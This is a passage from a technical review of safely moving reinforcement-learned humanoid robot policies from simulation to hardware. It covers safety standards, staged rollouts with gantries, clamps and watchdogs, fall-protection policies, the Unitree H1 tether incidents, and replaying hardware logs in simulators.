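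Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the American company Figure AI, sued the company in November 2025, alleging that it had fired him for raising safety concerns. VnExpress' *Engineer says he was fired* quotes his claim that a malfunctioning robot cut a gash a quarter of an inch (6 millimetres) deep into a steel refrigerator door. Futurism adds the allegation that the robot narrowly missed an employee. According to Notebookcheck, Figure AI denies wrongdoing and says it fired him for poor performance.

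A robot can also hurt someone who is taking it apart. Plant Services' *Tesla targeted by $51 million lawsuit* (2025) reports a technician's allegation that a FANUC factory arm knocked him unconscious while he and an engineer were trying to disassemble it. His claim is unproven, and the arm was neither a humanoid nor part of a hardware trial. But a failed trial often ends with a technician opening a damaged machine, so the danger may continue after the run.

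None of these reports links the dangerous movement to a simulator exploit. They also can't show how often tests go wrong, because a video of a kick spreads much further than one of an uneventful test. The engineers stood within reach of robots that could kick, so the practical lesson is to keep more distance during tests, whatever causes the movement.

### What the safety standards cover

Factory arms conventionally run by themselves behind a fence that keeps people out. Someone who has to work inside the fence moves the robot slowly and holds a switch that stops it when released. The main standard for such robots is ISO 10218. Its first part, revised in February 2025, applies only to industrial environments and excludes uses where the public has access (ISO, 2025). That part treats the robot as an incomplete machine, so it is not enough on its own to determine the layout of a test area.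 The second part covers integrating the robot into its surroundings.

Existing standards leave a gap for balancing robots, according to a proposal published by the British standards body BSI. ISO 10218 does not address the risks of robots that move around. ISO 3691-4, on driverless industrial trucks, excludes robots that need active control to stay upright, and ISO 13482, on service robots, does not apply to industrial sites.

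ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill the gap. ISO listed it as a working draft in June 2025. By June 2026 it had become a committee draft, which the committee reviews before a later version goes to a wider vote. The German standards body DIN began a project in March 2026 to adopt it as a German and European standard.

Even if ISO publishes the draft unchanged, it will not cover every hardware trial. It applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access, so it would not cover a stage show. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction of travel an operator fully controls, which may rule out some remote-controlled demonstrations. It covers hazards when robots "are used as intended", along with foreseeable misuse. A trial of an unproven policy does not fit that description well, because the trial is meant to find out whether the robot will behave as intended. ISO plans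 a second part on integrating these robots into particular applications, and rules about the space around the robots seem to fit better there.

Until then, a laboratory has to work out much of its test area from its own assessment of the risks. A rough minimum for the clear distance is

d = v · T + H,

where v is the robot's top speed, T the time from the start of a fault until the robot is on the ground, and H its height. For a robot of the PM01's height moving at 2 metres a second, with T at 1 second, the distance is about 3.4 metres. Flying parts, or a person walking towards the robot, would require more.

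National rules are also developing. In the United States, a new third part of the R15.08 standard for industrial mobile robots sets out users' responsibilities for safe operation on their own sites, according to ANSI. China's industry ministry proposed at least 100 standards for humanoids by 2028, including test methods, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026) reports that in December the ministry invited comments on plans for mandatory standards on humanoids' mechanical and electrical safety. These Chinese standards were still being planned, with no requirements yet in force.

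*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, found that standards lag behind the technology. This lag matters more as robots leave their enclosures. Koetsier expects humanoids to begin working without fences within 18 months and thinks the standards for this are far from ready.

### When another simulated check is worth running

Because a damaging fall costs so much more than an ordinary session, a team may want to run one more check before the trial. Whether that pays depends on how likely the policy is to break the robot and how likely the check is to notice. A check is worth its cost if

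p · q · D > K + (1 − p) · f · A.

Here p is the chance that the policy would damage the robot in the next session, q the chance that the check catches such a policy, and D the cost of the damage. K is the cost of running the check, f the chance that it raises a false alarm about a harmless policy, and A the cost of investigating that alarm. The formula assumes that the team fixes any fault it finds, and that the fix costs the same before and after the trial.

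Take the $7,800 from the table as D. Suppose that three of a team's last thirty new policies damaged the robot, so that p is about 10%. The check consists of reading the command logs for rapid reversals and excessive torque. It takes an engineer two hours ($120), catches 40% of damaging policies and flags 5% of harmless ones, each of which costs a day's work ($480). The left side is then

0.10 × 0.40 × 7,800 = $312,

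and the right side is

120 + 0.90 × 0.05 × 480 = $142.

The check saves about $170 for each policy, on average.

If the policy passes the first check, the chance that it would damage the robot falls from 10% to 6.6%. To be worth running, a second check with the same running cost and false alarm rate would have to catch at least 28% of the damaging policies that the first one missed. Running the policy in another simulator with realistic motor limits might catch that many, but repeating the first check with a new random seed almost certainly would not. The second simulator would offer no protection against an exploit that works in both, even if it were free to run.

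The calculation leaves out injuries. Putting a price on them would make nearly any check look worthwhile, but about one in fifteen of the policies that passed the first check would still break the robot. Keeping people out of the robot's reach protects them from those policies too, even if the estimate of p is badly wrong.

If padding or a harness prevented nine out of ten damaging falls from doing harm, the expected saving from the first check would drop from $312 to $31, well below its cost of $142. The team would then do better to go straight to the robot, where a trial can also reveal exploits that the simulated check would miss.

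## Staged rollout and safety harnesses

A team that takes an untested policy straight to the robot can still start with the robot restrained. In a staged rollout, the team moves the policy to free operation in steps and sets a condition for taking each one. A safety harness limits the damage during these steps by combining physical restraints, such as a gantry (an overhead frame that holds the robot by a strap), with software limits on the motors.

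Laboratories and manufacturers have published many parts of such a sequence, but seldom all of it. The table puts the parts in order. Its conditions are reasonable minimums, and each team has to add its own numbers.

| Stage | Go on when | Can expose | Cannot expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare inputs and outputs with the training code | Every number agrees, position by position | Swapped inputs, wrong units, a faulty export | Any error in the simulator |
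| 2. Run the real control software against a simulated robot | The robot stays stable when messages arrive late | Timing and communication faults | Wrong masses, friction or contact |
| 3. Test single joints on a bench | Each joint turns the right way and responds as it did in simulation | Mixed-up motors, wrong stiffness or damping, friction | Balance, and forces between joints |
| 4. Hang the robot from a gantry | It holds fixed poses without vibrating, and the emergency stop works | Reversed joints, conflicts between controllers | Balance and foot contact |
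| 5. Stand with support | It stands with the strap slack | Sagging joints, errors in weight distribution | Faults that only movement brings out |
| 6. Move slowly and freely | The strap takes no load in the planned number of runs | Slipping, drifting, reliance on false contact | Torque limits and overheating |
| 7. Use the full speed and range | Torque, current and temperature stay within limits | Reliance on impossible torque, hard landings | Conditions outside the laboratory |
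| 8. Add disturbances | It recovers from the planned pushes and slips | Reliance on undisturbed movement | Disturbances nobody thought of |
| 9. Use it in the field | The failure rate stays below an agreed limit | Unforeseen surroundings, wear | Failures too rare for the hours of use |

An exploit that depends on foot contact cannot appear until the robot's feet carry its weight. A policy can therefore pass the first four stages perfectly even if its simulated score depended on a flaw in how the simulator models the floor.

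### Checks before the robot moves

The deployment software has to give the policy the same information as the training code did, and the real motors have to respond as the simulated ones did. *Deploy to Real Robot*, a guide for a small four-legged Unitree robot, describes deployment in roughly these terms. A team can check the first requirement without a robot by feeding one recorded state to both programs and comparing the policy's inputs and outputs.

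*Porting NVIDIA Sonic to the AgiBot X2 Ultra*, a self-published 2026 report by Claude Opus, Chekuri and colleagues, describes four such checks. The report, whose first listed author is an AI model, covers the transfer of a motion-copying policy to a humanoid with 31 joints. Two of the checks compare the policy's inputs with reference values from training, one compares two simulators, and one tests whether the robot can at least stand still under the exported network's control. All four reduce many numbers to summary figures, so they missed a fault that put correct values in the wrong positions. The team now recommends comparing every position separately.

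After the corrections, the exported network's commands differed from the original's by less than two millionths of a radian over 150 control steps. This agreement shows that the robot will run the policy the team trained, including any behavior that exploits the simulator.

The second stage adds the robot's firmware, the low-level software that reads its sensors and passes commands to its motors. Menlo, which develops the Asimov humanoid, describes in *Understanding Your Simulation Environment* how it runs the real firmware against a simulated pair of legs. The firmware exchanges messages with simulated motors over a virtual version of the robot's data bus, the shared line that connects its electronics. It also receives simulated motion-sensor readings and calculates the direction of gravity from them, using the same code that runs on the robot.

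Menlo then adds a delay to the simulated motors' responses. Menlo's *Noise is all you need* reports that the real motor's response time fluctuates, although its data sheet lists 0.4 milliseconds. The tests therefore draw delays from about 0.4 to 2 milliseconds, according to Menlo's *Practical Issues in Policy Deployment*.

Message order also caused problems. The firmware requested the motors' positions in sequence, but the replies could arrive in a different order. The policy overcorrected for these stale, reordered readings as if they were real deviations, which made the legs oscillate. Waiting for the replies in the expected order solved only part of the problem. The policy had also trained with too little damping in simulation, so Menlo had to fix that as well.

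Bench tests check the motors themselves. The simplest mistake is to give a motor the wrong address, so that a command for the knee moves the ankle. Menlo's instructions require someone to assign and verify all 25 addresses, one motor at a time, before assembling the robot.

A bench test can also check whether a joint responds as it did in simulation. Many policies output target angles, which a simple controller turns into torque:

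τ = Kp · (a − q) − Kd · q̇,

where a is the target angle, q the actual angle and q̇ the joint's speed. Kp sets the stiffness of the joint and Kd its damping. Suppose a joint moves a limb with a moment of inertia of 0.1 kg·m², with Kp at 100 and Kd at 2 in the usual units. If the target jumps, the limb will overshoot it by 35% of the jump. If friction in the real gearbox acts like another 2 units of damping, the overshoot is only 8%. A policy that has learned to use the larger swing will bring the foot up short, and a technician can see this on a table before anyone has to catch a falling robot.

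Claude Opus and colleagues propose five tests that need no policy. The team would let the robot sway passively, sweep each joint through its range, measure the pull of gravity on a hanging arm, drop a foot onto the floor, and record how each joint responds to a sudden command. It has not yet run these tests. The foot-drop test would be the most relevant to contact exploits because it would compare a real impact with a simulated one.

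Before running a policy, a team can also have the whole robot follow a fixed motion. *Real Robot Deployment Setup*, instructions for a stair-jumping policy on the Unitree Go1, has the robot raise and lower its body along a preset path. If the operator ends the program, the joints return to a damped state in which they resist movement without holding a position.

### From the gantry to the floor

The robot doesn't move during the AgiBot team's first run on the gantry. The software sends the joints a standing pose with stiffness and damping set to zero, so the torque in the formula above is also zero. This dry run tests the whole chain of programs, including the recorder and the emergency functions. The operator starts a live run only after a dry run finishes without problems.

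Start-up procedures for Unitree's humanoids are similar. The motors begin without torque, which a person can confirm by shaking the limbs by hand. The robot then moves to a default pose. The policy starts only after the operator has lowered the robot on its hoist until its feet touch the floor.

Test runs with the robot suspended can reveal conflicts that a simulator with a single controller leaves out. AgiBot's built-in controller and the new policy's software both sent commands to the motors during the handover, and the motors whirred for about 1.6 seconds. The team shortened this to 0.2 seconds by keeping a connection to the built-in controller open and checking its state 20 times a second.

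The most delicate moment is the change from hanging to standing. MyBotShop's *H1 User Manual* requires an operator to support the Unitree H1 the whole time it is standing up, using the rope of the protective frame or a bracket on the robot's back. Under FFTAI's instructions for the Fourier GR2 humanoid, the operator waits until the robot stands firmly before handing control to a user's program.

A robot on a strap may look as if it is standing by itself when it isn't. Treat it as a stiff pole with mass m at height h. The strap pulls upwards with a constant force F at height a, and a length ℓ of strap runs from there to the gantry. For a small lean θ, gravity tips the robot with a torque of m·g·h·θ about its feet, while the strap pulls it back with F·a·(1 + a/ℓ)·θ. The robot stays up without any balance control if

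F · a · (1 + a/ℓ) > m · g · h.

If the robot's centre of mass is 0.7 metres above the ground and the strap is attached at 1.2 metres, with another metre of strap above that, a strap tension of 27% of the robot's weight is enough to keep it from falling. At 10%, the robot would still fall, but more slowly than without the strap. A team should therefore measure the tension, or keep the strap visibly slack, before concluding that a policy can balance.

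During slow free motion, the strap should hang loose enough that it doesn't help the robot balance, but still catch the robot before it hits the floor. This stage is the first real test of how well the simulator modeled contact with the floor. The robot may slip, scuff its feet or drift to one side. Drift alone is weak evidence against the policy, because Menlo reports that small asymmetries in the robot can cause it. Carefully adjusting the joints' home positions before each session removes some of this drift.

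### Full speed, pushes and the field

Success at low speed is weak evidence of success at high speed, because the torque needed to accelerate a limb grows with the square of the speed. When the AIREC team replayed its robot's motions at a third of the training frequency, this part of the torque fell to about a ninth. Going from half speed to full speed in one step therefore quadruples it, while going from 90% to 100% raises it by only 23%. However, a balancing robot can't do everything slowly, because gravity determines how quickly it must react once it starts to tip.

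The full-speed stage is the first that can expose a policy's reliance on simulated motors without limits. It should last long enough for the motors to warm up and the battery to run down. Logs of current and temperature matter as much as whether the robot stays up, since a policy that walks well at 98% of a motor's limit has almost no capacity left to recover when someone bumps into the robot.

*SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides a useful checklist of disturbances. Experiments on hardware revealed six common causes of falls: noisy sensors, outside forces, slipping feet, tripping, delays, and a mismatch between the robot's real and modelled dynamics. The paper's simulated tests include obstacles up to 15 centimetres high, delays up to 200 milliseconds and combinations of up to three causes. A laboratory can reproduce the milder versions with pushes, slippery mats and software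 delays. It should spread the pushes over the stride, because pushing at one fixed moment can give misleading results, as it did with Bora's simulated humanoid.

Field use exposes a robot to conditions that nobody chose to test, such as the glass walls Spot encountered in an ordinary building. The criterion for continuing a rollout should include a maximum failure rate and a minimum number of runs, because "no serious problems so far" could describe five runs or five thousand. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, for example, requires 299 runs without a failure.

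### Preflight checks, clamps and watchdogs

A preflight check looks for faults immediately before each run. On the AgiBot X2, it checks the angle, speed and effort of each joint, the tilt of the body, and whether the motion sensor is still and measures the right strength of gravity. It also confirms that all groups of joints are sending data and that no other program is commanding the motors. The limits are looser for the arms and legs than for the waist and head. A preflight check should also cover battery charge, since MyBotShop warns that the H1 falls if either of its two batteries runs out.

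Checks before a run catch a bad starting state but don't show what the policy will do next. During the run, clamps limit each command before it reaches the motor. A torque clamp limits the joint's torque directly, while a position clamp limits its target angle.

A position clamp also limits the torque a joint can produce. Policies often command an angle beyond the one the joint needs to reach, because the torque depends on the distance to the target. If Kp is 100 newton-metres per radian and a joint is at rest in its standing position, a target 0.5 radians away produces 50 newton-metres. If the clamp limits the target to 0.3 radians from that position, the joint can produce only 30 newton-metres. That may protect the gearbox, but it may also stop the robot from catching itself.

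Some teams also smooth the commands. Claude Opus and colleagues tested a filter that suppresses rapid changes, with cutoff frequencies of 8 and 5 hertz. At 5 hertz, the upper body moved more smoothly, but the leg commands became busier. The team attributes this to the legs doing more of the balancing while the arms made wider movements. The filter's delay may also have contributed. A simple filter delays slow commands by 1/(2πf) seconds, where f is the cutoff frequency, or 20 milliseconds at 8 hertz and 32 at 5. If the policy never encountered this delay in training, the filter widens the reality gap.

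A watchdog is a small independent program that takes over when a measurement crosses a limit. The AgiBot's watchdog checks the body's tilt at every control step and commands a fixed holding pose if the tilt is too large. The threshold has to allow the leans in an expressive gesture but leave time to react. For a robot with its mass at a height of 0.7 metres, the lean roughly doubles every 0.2 seconds once the fall is under way. Raising the threshold from 20 to 40 degrees would therefore shorten the warning by about 0.2 seconds.

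### Filters that override the policy

A tilt limit treats a 20-degree lean the same whether the robot is recovering or falling. A runtime filter instead estimates whether the robot could still avoid failure after the policy's next action and, if not, replaces that action with a safer one.

Hsu, Ren and colleagues (2022) built such a filter for robot navigation in *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real*. They trained one policy to reach its goal and a backup policy to avoid collisions. Write g(s) for the robot's margin from failure in state s, such as its distance from the nearest wall. The safety value V(s) is the smallest margin the robot will have from then on if it does its best to stay safe. In its simplest form, without the discounting that makes it easier to learn, it satisfies

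V(s) = min{ g(s), maxₐ V(s′) },

where s′ is the state that follows action a. A negative value means that failure is unavoidable, even if the robot hasn't hit anything yet. When the goal-seeking policy proposes an action that would make the value too low, the backup policy's action takes its place.

A wheeled robot that drives towards a wall at 1 m/s and can decelerate at 2 m/s² needs 0.25 metres to stop. At 0.4 metres from the wall it has 0.15 metres to spare, but at 0.2 metres the backup policy can't prevent a collision. A good filter therefore brakes before the robot gets within 0.25 metres of the wall.

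If the filter learned these distances in a simulator with too much grip, they will be too short. On a floor where the robot can brake only half as hard, it needs 0.5 metres to stop. The filter would still let it keep driving at 0.4 metres from the wall, and the robot would hit it. Hsu and colleagues also calculate statistical lower bounds on safety in new environments, and they tested the method on a four-legged robot in real indoor spaces. Like the bound in Muratore and colleagues' training method, these bounds hold only if new environments come from the distribution used to calculate them.

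A filter also changes what a trial tests. If the robot reaches its goal in 20 runs but the backup policy prevents a collision in six of them, the result supports deploying the two policies together. Those six runs should not count as successes of the goal-seeking policy alone.

### Learning to fall with less damage

SafeFall, a system from Meng and colleagues for the Unitree G1, combines a fall predictor with a protective policy that controls how the robot lands. The predictor is a small recurrent network that receives the body's tilt and rotation and the joints' angles and speeds. If it predicts an unavoidable fall, the protective policy replaces the walking policy.

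To train the predictor, the team disturbed a walking policy in 81,920 simulated runs. A fall doesn't become unavoidable at an exact moment, so the team labelled the first two thirds of the time before impact as safe and a short period just before impact as falling, and left out the uncertain part in between. When the falling period was the last 0.2 seconds, the predictor gave 0.41 seconds of warning and mistook 0.06% of stable states for falls. With a period of 0.4 seconds, the warning grew to 0.70 seconds and the false-alarm rate to 0.16%.

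The predictor makes 50 decisions a second with an error rate of 0.06%. If each decision were independent and ordinary walking were as difficult as the test data, it would throw the robot to the ground about every 33 seconds. Both assumptions are probably too pessimistic, because errors tend to cluster and the test data came from disturbed walking. Controlled pushes on the real G1 produced no false alarms. A team should still measure false alarms per hour of normal operation before relying on the predictor.

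The protective policy learned from penalties for contact forces, joint loads and excessive torque. A force on the head or hands counted 2,000 times as much as the same force on the torso or thighs. In most simulated falls, the robot pulled in its legs so that its lower body landed first. On hardware, it braced with its elbows and turned its hands away from the ground.

The paper's most impressive figures come from more than 5,000 simulated falls. The baseline in its abstract is a robot whose walking policy keeps running until impact. A more realistic baseline is a robot that switches to damping, in which the joints only resist movement.

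| Average peak in simulated falls | Walking policy | Damping | SafeFall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint torque (newton-metres) | 613 | 304 | 132 |
| Contact force (newtons) | 4,036 | 3,138 | 1,279 |
| Falls with contact on protected parts | 99% | 56% | 0.7% |

In simulation, SafeFall reduced torque by 78.4% and contact force by 68.3% compared with the walking policy, and by about 57% and 59% compared with damping. On the real G1, peak impulse (force multiplied by time) over 100 milliseconds, measured with motion capture, was 286.1 newton-seconds with SafeFall and 367.1 with damping, a reduction of 22.1%. This agrees with the simulation, where a similar measure fell by 18%. The much larger reductions in force and torque remain unconfirmed on hardware because nobody measured them on the robot.

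Meng and colleagues don't report how many real falls they compared. The absolute impulses are also puzzling, because 286 newton-seconds would change a 35-kilogram robot's speed by about 8 metres a second, more than twice what its centre of mass could gain by falling 70 centimetres. The relative reduction may still be right if the measurement overstated both impulses by the same factor.

Protective policies can also exploit their training. Shi, Lyu and Wang (2025), in *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, first rewarded a simulated G1 for bracing with its arms. The robot learned to push its arms straight against the ground, which would probably break a real robot's joints. The team replaced this reward with penalties for impacts and strain on the joints, and the robot learned to bend its arms into a triangle. Meng and colleagues had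 to exclude forces between neighbouring body parts from their contact penalty because slight overlaps in the simulated shapes produced enormous false impacts.

The simulations by Shi and colleagues also give a reason not to cut the power during a fall. Of the four responses they compared, letting the joints go limp was the worst on all three measures: contact force, the energy of the moving parts, and impacts at the joints' end stops.

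*Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a broader protective policy for the G1, which tries to prevent a fall, softens it if that fails, and then stands the robot up. Such a policy could save many repairs, but early trials still need a gantry, because the policy is itself trained in simulation and testing it on hardware means letting the robot fall. SafeFall also works reliably only on flat or nearly flat ground, and Meng and colleagues note that stairs and ledges often cause the worst damage.

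### The H1 that thrashed on its tether

A video that spread in May 2025 shows a Unitree H1 hanging from a frame and suddenly starting to flail, while two men near it jump out of the way. Nobody was hurt, and heise's *Malfunction* reports that one of the men repositioned the suspension device, which had slipped, and switched the robot off.

The reports disagree about the cause:

- heise thought an error in the code probably responsible, and Ngo (2025), in *Which humanoid robot shocked the internet by attacking factory workers?*, cited preliminary reports of a coding error.
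- TechSpot called the cause unclear. Unitree had not commented on it, or on whether the video was authentic.
- New Atlas' *Why did this humanoid robot go nuts and nearly injure its handlers?* passed on a theory from a YouTube channel. The robot hung by its head, and the tether may have affected its balance so that it reacted as if it were falling. Unitree had not confirmed this either.
- Fox News' *'CyberGuy': Humanoid robot malfunctions, sparks viral panic* presented the tether theory as the conclusion of investigators, without naming any.

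The theory is physically plausible. Gravity pulls a standing robot further over when it leans, so its policy learns to push against the floor with its feet. If the robot is hanging, gravity instead pulls it back when it swings. If its feet don't reach the floor, the usual corrections barely change its lean, and the policy may make larger and larger ones. But no published log shows that this happened, and a news report's more confident wording isn't additional evidence, so the cause remains unknown.

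A separate case from July 2025, in which an H1 brought down its crane, has a better source. *'Fighter' humanoid robot thrashes violently, sparking safety fears* (Ngo, 2025) reports that Cix Liv of the robot-fighting company REK said his team had run a full-body policy while the robot's feet were off the ground. Liv was well placed to know, but nobody has independently verified the clip, and some viewers suspected a publicity stunt. His explanation also doesn't establish what happened in May.

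Even a sound walking policy could thrash if its training never included hanging in the air. While the robot is suspended, the team should therefore use fixed poses or slow preset motions. If the team has to run the walking policy on a gantry, it should first lower the robot until its feet carry weight.

### How a harness changes the verdict

The H1 cases suggest that a harness can make a good policy fail, but it probably more often makes a bad one look better. The AgiBot team recorded three motions on the gantry and ran the same policy through the same motions in simulation, where the robot had no strap. At the end of each recording, the software stopped using the policy and moved the joints to a standing pose over two seconds, without correcting the robot's balance. After one recording of arm gestures, the simulated robot pitched to about −85 degrees, almost flat on the ground, while the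 gantry kept the real one within a few degrees of upright.

Claude Opus and colleagues call this the clearest evidence in their data that the gantry was helping the robot balance. It doesn't prove that the real robot would have fallen without the strap, since the simulated contact or balance could be wrong. But a fall would be unsurprising and unrelated to the policy. The watchdog may have the same weakness. Holding a fixed pose is reasonable when a strap carries the robot, but on an open floor it might only turn a stumble into a stiff fall.

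The gantry also made it harder to compare simulated and real walking. In a 15-second walk with a turn, the simulated robot's heading ended at 166 degrees and the real one's at −6.5, although most joint angles agreed to within about five degrees. Wrong floor friction in the simulator could explain the difference in heading, but so could the strap, which restrained the real robot while the simulated one turned freely.

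Software limits are harder to notice than a tight strap. For the first runs, the AgiBot team kept each joint's target within 0.30 radians (17 degrees) of the standing pose. This clamp turned out to limit every wrist and shoulder-yaw joint (the joint that rotates the arm) in steady operation. The log didn't show this because the software recorded the policy's commands before clamping them. The team later widened the limit to 0.80 radians.

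A safety clamp that limits motor commands can hide an exploit. If a policy earned its simulated score by whipping the robot's arms through a range that real motors can't manage, the clamp would remove that movement and the robot might look calm. The whipping returns when the limit is widened. The clamp can also remove a useful movement and lead the team to blame the simulator. To tell what the robot actually did, the team needs to log the commands before and after the clamp, and the share of time in which they differed.

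The AgiBot comparison used the same clamp and command filter in simulation and on hardware, so the two recordings are comparable, but neither shows how the policy behaves with its full range. Claude Opus and colleagues therefore make no claims about foot contact, free balance or motors at their limits. They used one robot and one version of the policy, so their numbers may not apply to other robots, though a hidden clamp could affect any robot.

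### What to repeat without the harness

The team should practise stopping the robot first, because every later run depends on it. Before removing the strap, they should repeat the normal exit, the emergency stop and the watchdog's response with the strap slack and mats on the floor. If the robot can't hold its final pose without active balance, it needs a different exit, such as kneeling or keeping a balance controller running until someone secures it.

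Once the strap is removed, standing, walking and turning need new runs, because the strap may have changed the forces under the feet. The fastest movements also need new runs, with each clamp at the setting planned for deployment. A clamp or filter that will be used in deployment can stay on, as long as the simulator and the trial both include it. The disturbance tests should come last, without the strap, because it can catch a pushed robot that would otherwise have to step to avoid falling.

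Most bench results remain valid unless someone replaces or repairs a motor. But a retrained policy should go back at least to the comparison of inputs and outputs, then repeat the suspended and supported stages, even if briefly. A small change in the reward can produce a very different gait, so the old policy's clean record is little evidence of how the new one will behave.

Earlier runs can count as successes in the estimate of performance without the harness only if the harness played no part in them. Suppose a team does 20 runs with a slack strap, and the strap catches the robot in three of them. Counting these three as failures gives a 95% upper bound of 34% on the failure rate. Dropping them because "the harness intervened" would leave 17 clean runs and a bound of 16%, which would be badly misleading because the three catches are the team's best evidence of what will happen without the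 strap.

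## Replaying hardware logs in the simulator

If the strap catches a robot in three runs out of 20, the team can use the recordings of those three failures to look for the cause in the simulator. Real-to-sim replay feeds logged hardware states or actions into the simulator to see where its predictions differ from the log. A simulator exploit should show up in this comparison, because the policy earned its score with movements that the simulator gets wrong. For the Open Ant, the rapid foot commands that failed to move the physical robot would have pushed the simulated one forward.

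### What to log

A replay needs the robot's starting state, the commands it received and the motion that followed. For a single motor, three signals can be enough. In *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation*, Kovalev, Chaikovskaia and colleagues (2026) logged only the commanded angle and the joint's measured angle and velocity, 500 times a second.

A walking robot's log must also include the position, orientation and speed of its body, which joint sensors can't measure. Many laboratories record these with motion capture, in which cameras around the room track the robot. If the robot handles objects, the log has to include their positions too.

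Timing errors in a hardware log can look like errors in the simulator's physics. A joint turning at 5 radians a second covers 0.05 radians, almost 3 degrees, in 10 milliseconds. If the command and sensor clocks disagree by 10 milliseconds, even a perfect simulator will seem wrong, so every data stream needs timestamps from a common clock.

The log should also contain the joint gains, the battery voltage and the commands before and after any clamp. If the policy is a recurrent network, the log should include the contents of its memory too. Without those contents, a team could not expect the drone policy of Wu and colleagues to give the same commands when restarted between two gaps.

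### One-step, open-loop and closed-loop replay

At step t, the logged state is xₜ and the logged command is uₜ. The simulator f calculates the next state using physical parameters θ, such as masses and friction coefficients.

One-step prediction starts the simulator from each logged state in turn and compares its next state with the log:

eₜ₊₁ = xₜ₊₁ − f(xₜ, uₜ; θ).

Every prediction starts from a measured state, so an error at one step can't spread to the next. This isolates the physics at each moment. If the errors are small while a foot is in the air and jump when it lands, the contact model is the most likely cause. The drawback is that errors have little time to grow in one step. If a simulated leg's acceleration is wrong by 0.5 m/s², a step of 2 milliseconds puts its speed off by 1 millimetre a second and its position by a thousandth of a millimetre, and sensor noise can easily hide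 both.

Open-loop replay starts from one logged state and then applies the whole sequence of logged commands:

x̂₀ = x₀, x̂ₜ₊₁ = f(x̂ₜ, uₜ; θ),

where x̂ₜ is the simulated state. Small errors now add up until they are visible. The policy doesn't run, so the difference can't come from the policy choosing other actions. If the team replays logged torques, it tests the simulated body and its contacts without the motor model. If it replays target angles, the simulated joint controllers have to turn them into torques, so errors in the motor model count too. A large mismatch with target angles and a small one with torques would point to the motors.

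A closed-loop rerun starts from the same state but lets the policy choose its own actions:

x̂₀ = x₀, ûₜ = π(ôₜ), x̂ₜ₊₁ = f(x̂ₜ, ûₜ; θ).

Here π is the policy and ôₜ is the observation the simulator generates from its current state. The rerun tests whether the simulator's errors change what the robot does. If the real robot fell but the simulated one keeps walking, the simulation is missing something that mattered, though it may be a push or a deployment fault rather than a physical parameter.

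Agreement in a closed-loop rerun is weaker evidence than it seems, because the policy can correct for the simulator's errors. Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap in Parallel-Link Leg Mechanisms*, studied a four-legged robot whose leg linkages form closed loops. Their basic simulator modeled each leg as a simple chain of joints and left out some of the linkages' inertia and damping. They trained policies in this simulator, with either ordinary or heavy randomization, and in two corrected versions of it. Each policy had to tilt the robot's body up and down five times a second while keeping its feet in place.

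In all four cases, simulated and real tilting speeds typically differed by less than 5% of the measured range. But the typical error in the force under the rear right foot was 27.1 newtons in the basic simulator with ordinary training and about 10 newtons in the corrected simulators. A team that compared only the body's motion would have judged all these simulators nearly equally good.

### Why a long replay of an unstable robot misleads

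The stiff-pole model of a standing robot, with the mass 1 metre above the ground, also shows how a small starting error grows during a replay. Even if the simulator is perfect and the replay applies exactly the recorded ankle torques, the replay will diverge from the robot's motion if it starts with the mass 1 millimetre from its true position. The torques are the same in both motions, so the gap between them changes only through gravity, which tips whichever pole leans further more strongly. For small leans, the gap grows by a factor of cosh(t · √(g/h)), just as the lean of an unpowered robot does.

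With h at 1 metre, the gap is 1.5 millimetres after 0.3 seconds, about 11 millimetres after one second and 26 centimetres after two. The real robot stayed upright because its policy kept correcting its lean. The replay applies the same corrections at the recorded times, regardless of how the simulated robot is leaning.

The final gap between simulator and hardware also reveals little about its cause. A simulator of a one-metre inverted pendulum that starts from exactly the right position but accelerates the mass sideways by an extra 0.0098 m/s², a thousandth of gravity, would be off by 10.5 millimetres after one second and 26 centimetres after two. A one-millimetre error in the measured starting position would also grow to about 26 centimetres in two seconds, so an engineer who adjusted friction or mass until the gap disappeared might be compensating for measurement error.

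On a test bench, by contrast, a joint's controller pulls it back towards the commanded angle, so the effect of a wrong starting angle fades. For the limb in the earlier bench test, with an inertia of 0.1, a stiffness of 100 and a damping of 2, that effect shrinks to about 1% of its original size within half a second. A long open-loop replay is useful here because the remaining error comes from the model.

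For walking robots, researchers usually cut the log into clips and restart the simulator from the measured state at the start of each. Sobanbabu, He and colleagues tried clips from 0.05 to 2 seconds long when fitting a simulator for a jumping Unitree Go2 (*Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning*, 2025). Short clips missed effects that build up over time, and open-loop replay became unstable over long ones. Mixing clips of random lengths from this range gave the best jumps.

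### Telling a delay from a lag

In system identification, engineers replay a hardware log in the simulator and adjust the simulator's parameters until its predictions fit the log. If the log contains too little variety, the parameters can be wrong even when the fit is excellent.

Suppose a real joint follows every command exactly, but 20 milliseconds late. An engineer models it as a first-order lag instead, in which the joint moves towards its target at a speed proportional to the remaining distance. If the command swings back and forth f times a second, each of these shifts the joint's motion by a certain part of a cycle. In degrees, the shifts are

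delay: 360 · f · T, lag: arctan(2π · f · τ),

where T is the delay and τ the time constant of the lag, both in seconds. With τ at 20.43 milliseconds, the two models agree at 2 hertz and disagree at 8.

| Frequency of the motion | Shift from a 20 ms delay | Shift from a 20.43 ms lag | Size of the swing with the lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hertz | 14.4° | 14.4° | 97% of the command |
| 8 hertz | 57.6° | 45.8° | 70% of the command |

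A pure delay doesn't change the size of the swing. The lag makes it 3% smaller at 2 hertz, which an engineer could easily attribute to a slightly weak motor. At 8 hertz, the lagged joint moves about 4 milliseconds earlier than the delayed one and loses almost a third of its swing. An engineer can therefore distinguish the two explanations using a log that contains both frequencies, but may not be able to with even an hour of motion at 2 hertz.

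The wrong choice could let a policy exploit the simulator. After a sudden command, the real joint doesn't move for 20 milliseconds. By then, the simulated joint with the lag has covered 62% of the distance. Training could favour a policy that uses this early movement to catch its balance, and slow test motions wouldn't reveal that the real joint can't move that early.

Hong and colleagues measured a real motor over a much wider range, with a torque signal that combined frequencies from 0.1 to 100 hertz. They fitted the ratio of the motor's velocity to its torque with

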